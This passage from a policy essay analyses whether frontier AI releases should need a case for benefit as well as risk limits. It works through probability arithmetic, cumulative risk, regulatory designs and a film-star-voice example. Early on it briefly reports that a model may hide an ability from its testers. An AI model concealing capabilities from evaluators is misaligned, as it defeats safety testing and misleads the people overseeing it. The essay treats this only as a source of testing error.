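0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,000, which is five times the limit. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

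Such mistakes are easy to make. Collman and colleagues note that a test establishes only the minimum a model can do, and that a model may hide an ability from its testers. A developer can also leave out a risk. Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its March 2025 policy because the company thought nobody understood that risk well enough yet.

A supporter of the risk-only rule can reply that doubt about risk calls for better evidence about risk. If more testing cut the 5% to 1%, the overall chance of disaster would fall to about 1 in 9,000. The reply is right, and a regulator should ask for the tests first. But some doubt will remain after all the testing a developer can afford, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. They have a reason to accept it if the model speeds up vaccine research, but not if it does nothing new. There is therefore still a case for requiring a benefit,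 though it gets weaker as testing improves.

### Small risks across many releases

If developers release 20 models, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. For 100 such models, it is about 9.5%. As with the hundred copies of product X, a regulator who checks each model separately never assesses the combined risk.

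A regulator who knew the benefits could choose which risks were worth taking. If five of the 20 models provided nearly all the benefit, releasing only those five would cut the chance of disaster to about 0.5%.

The 2% figure depends on the risks being independent. If all 20 models shared one hidden flaw, and the only doubt was whether that flaw would lead to disaster, the total chance could stay at 1 in 1,000. Refusing the twentieth model would also leave its customers using the nineteenth, which has its own risk, so the refusal may reduce the total risk by less than the sum suggests.

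A bigger problem is that the test B > R doesn't rank models. If each of the 20 has a benefit slightly above its risk, they all pass the two-condition rule and the total risk is still 2%. Only a cap on the total risk would prevent this. Under a cap of 1%, the regulator could allow ten of the models and would have to choose which. Choosing the first to apply would reward haste, and an auction would favour the most profitable. Comparing benefits would favour the most useful, if someone could measure how useful each model is.

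That small risks add up is therefore a good argument for capping total risk, and benefit is one way to decide how to divide the risk the cap allows. Neither Amodei nor Hassabis includes such a cap in his plan, although Hassabis would let his standards body coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

### What a written case can expose

A benefit case also commits a developer to claims that others can check. The AI Now Institute wants evidence of efficacy to replace "breezy assertions that AI is inherently innovative". Collman and colleagues similarly invite developers to publish the numbers behind their belief that the risk is worth taking, and predict that these numbers would be poorly justified.

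Companies rarely seem to produce evidence of benefit unless someone demands it. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for studies of every AI-enabled medical device that FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had links to registered prospective trials, and only three had studies of outcomes such as death, illness or return to hospital. The search may have missed unregistered work, and a program that measures bones on an X-ray may not need a trial of its effect on deaths. Even so, three is very few, and Lunde partly blames the practice of clearing devices by comparison with older ones.

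Requiring companies to publish a case for benefit can be useful even if, as a sceptic would expect, they respond with pages of agreeable prose. Anthropic's first discussion of benefits was brief, but it let readers see that the company cited discounts and user counts instead of results. AI Now Institute's *FDA for AI* (2024), a memo on a discussion among former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists, adds that a company's records give regulators something to enforce later. These points show that developers should publish a case, but not that officials should be able to refuse a model because the case is weak.

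### Whether buyers are better judges than officials

Opponents of a benefit requirement can argue that customers know things about a model's benefits that regulators don't. A software company, for example, knows whether a model saves its programmers time. Amodei makes the more general point, which he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make the right decisions about complicated economic trade-offs.

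Customers make mistakes, as the buyers of phenylephrine and METR's programmers did, but a more serious problem is that they have little reason to consider harm to anyone else. The Progressive's *The AI Race is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) mentions insurers that use AI to automate the denial of care. An insurer may judge very well how much the software saves, but a wrong denial harms the patient.

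Courts can correct some of this by making companies pay for the harm they cause, so that the product's price reflects its risk. Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* relays the point that companies are already liable for discrimination in hiring, whether a person or an algorithm makes the decision. Liability works much less well for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. The objection therefore holds when the buyer bears most of the risk or the maker can pay for the damage, but not when outsiders face catastrophic risk. Even then, a regulator could use customers' records as evidence of benefit instead of guessing.

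### Later discoveries and the cost of delay

Hassabis compares advanced AI to the discovery of electricity or fire. An official who asked in 1880 for a full list of electricity's uses would have missed most of its value. Someone may likewise find the best use of a model a year after its release, and a benefit test before release could prevent that discovery.

Suppose a model has a risk of 2 and a known benefit of 1, like product X, and there is a one in ten chance that users will find a use worth another 30. Its expected benefit is 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 4, more than its risk, so it should pass. But every developer can claim a one in ten chance of a large benefit. Users may also discover new harms. Amodei makes this point by citing the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

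A developer can reduce the guesswork by explaining what its model does that existing models cannot, since a model with no new ability is unlikely to lead to a great discovery. It can also give the model to a limited group first and see what they find. The objection still counts against demanding firm proof before release, but not against a second review six months later, at least for a hosted model.

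Waiting for proof also harms people, as the studies of drug approval show, and Reason argues that slow approvals lead to more deaths than quick ones followed by withdrawals. Suppose 19 of 20 models each do a net 40 units of good a year and the twentieth does a net 1 unit of harm. A review that delays all 20 by three months loses 19 × 10 = 190 units of good to avoid a harm of 1 unit a year. If rejections are rare and the harm they prevent is small, even a short delay can do more harm than the review prevents.

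But the review need not add any delay. The testers Hassabis proposes would have up to 30 days with each model, and other reviewers could read the benefit case in that time. While they wait, customers miss only the improvement over the previous model. Delay is a decisive objection to requiring a long trial of every model before release, but a weak one to requiring a short case that the developer prepares alongside its safety tests.

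### Favouritism, and benefit as an excuse for danger

The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that high compliance costs could reduce the number of developers and so help the largest companies. It also expects a regulator of a new technology to depend on industry for expertise, which makes it easier for industry to influence the rules. Marcus had the same fear in 2023, although he wanted a benefit test. An established developer can easily collect evidence of benefit from its millions of customers, while a newcomer has no customers to study.

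The cost of a benefit case is manageable. A regulator could exempt small developers, as Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier. The remaining developers can usually afford a report, since training one frontier model already cost about $100 million in 2024, according to *Certified Safe*. A newcomer could also rely on trials with a few hundred volunteers.

Political abuse is harder to prevent. An official who calls a model dangerous can be asked for the test that shows it, but few tests could refute a claim that a model contributes too little to society, and an official might make that claim about a chatbot that criticises the government. Amodei wants protection against political favouritism even for decisions about four defined risks, and benefit is a far broader subject. Officials can also abuse a safety review, and published criteria and a right to appeal would help with both, but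 courts would have much less basis for deciding an appeal about social value. This is the hardest objection to answer if officials can refuse a model for lack of benefit, though a duty to publish a benefit case mostly avoids it.

The last objection, from people who want stricter rules, is that a developer allowed to argue about benefits could say its model might cure cancer and ask the regulator to overlook a risk above the limit. The weighing and exception rules allow this, and Marcus's 2023 formula would too.

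The two-condition rule formally forbids letting benefits offset excess risk, but someone who has just read about a possible cure may still give a lower estimate of the risk, R. A regulator can guard against this by having separate staff decide on risk first, without seeing the benefit case. With this safeguard, the objection applies only to the weighing and exception rules.

### Five possible designs

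A government could get developers to consider benefit with or without giving the regulator power to refuse a model for offering too little. In all five designs below, the regulator also refuses any model whose risk exceeds the limit T.

| Design | Who writes the benefit case | Who checks it | Evidence | If the case fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | Nobody | Nobody | None | Does not apply |
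| Published statement | Developer | Public and outside reviewers; regulator checks that it is complete and honest | Specific claims, with the data behind them | Critics can object; the regulator can fine a developer for a missing or false statement |
| Benefit test above a risk level | Developer, if the risk is above a floor F | Regulator | Comparison with existing models, with stronger proof for higher risks | Developer reduces the risk to F or below, or withholds the model |
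| Approval by class of use | An industry body or agency, once for each class | Agency for that sector | Trials or records from that use | Developer may not offer the model for that use |
| Full two-condition rule | Developer, for every model | Regulator | Proof that the benefit exceeds the residual risk | Regulator refuses the model |

Amodei's and Hassabis's plans both belong in the first row. They avoid political judgements about benefit and cost the least, but they rely only on better testing to address doubtful risk limits.

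Requiring developers to publish a statement of benefits would go a little further than Anthropic's present policy, because a regulator could punish false claims. The requirement suits the current state of the evidence, since developers could admit what they don't know without losing permission to release. But a developer who doesn't mind criticism could publish an empty statement and release its model anyway.

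With a benefit test above a risk level, the regulator approves a model if R ≤ F, or if F < R ≤ T and B > R. Unlike in the exception rule, benefit can justify only a risk between F and T, where doubt about safety matters most. This design spares developers of very safe models the paperwork of showing benefit, as Fischhoff's floor would. But the regulator has to tell whether a model's risk is above or below F, which is harder than checking it against a single limit. Developers will also have a strong reason to report a risk just under F.

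Benefit is much easier to define when regulators approve AI separately for each class of use. The Progressive argues that a hospital's diagnostic tool and a teenager's mental health chatbot need separate analyses of risk and benefit. Agencies could also vary how much proof they require. AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do* recommends matching the rigour of a review to the product's area of use.

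FDA is already considering something similar for medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an August paper in which the agency would grade a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The maker would first test the device's medical knowledge, communication and safety, much as a medical school examines a student. It would then confirm that the device works in realistic conditions, using old patient records in some cases and a full trial in others. The paper does not bind FDA, but it shows what a regulator can ask for when it knows how a product will be used.

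Approval by class would still have to come on top of a risk limit for the model itself, however, because a terrorist can ask a model for help whether its developer sells it for medicine or for bookkeeping. Developers can also avoid review by how they describe a product. The Progressive notes that many mental health chatbots reach the public as "wellness" tools, with less scrutiny than people would expect for something that gives health advice.

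The full two-condition rule gives the most weight to the arguments about consent and doubt. It is the only design that requires an assessment of every model's own benefit and allows refusal of any model that lacks it. It is also the most exposed to the objections about late discoveries and political abuse, and it requires comparing benefit with risk for a general-purpose model, which nobody has yet done convincingly.

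### One low-value release under each design

Suppose a developer retrains its main model to speak in the voices of old film stars and wants to release it as a separate model. The new model is no better at programming, medicine or anything else than the one already on sale. The retraining may have weakened some safeguards, so testers put the added risk at 2, well within a limit of 10. Customers would enjoy the voices, a benefit worth 1. These are product X's figures, and both are marginal, so the comparison is fair.

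With no benefit requirement, the developer passes the safety tests and releases the model. The public loses 1 unit, and nobody has to notice.

If the developer has to publish a statement explaining what the new model adds, an honest one would be very short. The developer may still go ahead, but a manager who has to sign the statement might ask whether the voices could be a setting in the existing model, with its safeguards intact.

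If a benefit test applies only above a risk floor, F, the result depends on where F is set. If F is 3, the model's risk is below the floor, and the model goes on sale without a benefit case. If F is 1, the developer has to show a benefit greater than 2, which it cannot do. It could still restore the weakened safeguards to reduce the risk to 1, and then it would not need to show any benefit.

A regulator that approves classes of use would probably classify the model as entertainment. If entertainment as a whole does more good than harm, this model would be approved because of the benefits of better ones, as a poor reactor design might be in Britain. The developer would still need the health regulator's approval to offer it as a film-star doctor.

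The full two-condition rule blocks the release because the model's benefit of 1 unit is less than its risk of 2. That decision is correct if the figures are accurate, but an error of slightly more than one unit in either figure would reverse it, and no current method can measure a frontier model's benefit or risk that precisely. If preparing and checking a benefit case takes resources worth 0.2 units, and the regulator reviews 20 models to find this one, the reviews use 4 units to prevent a net loss of 1.
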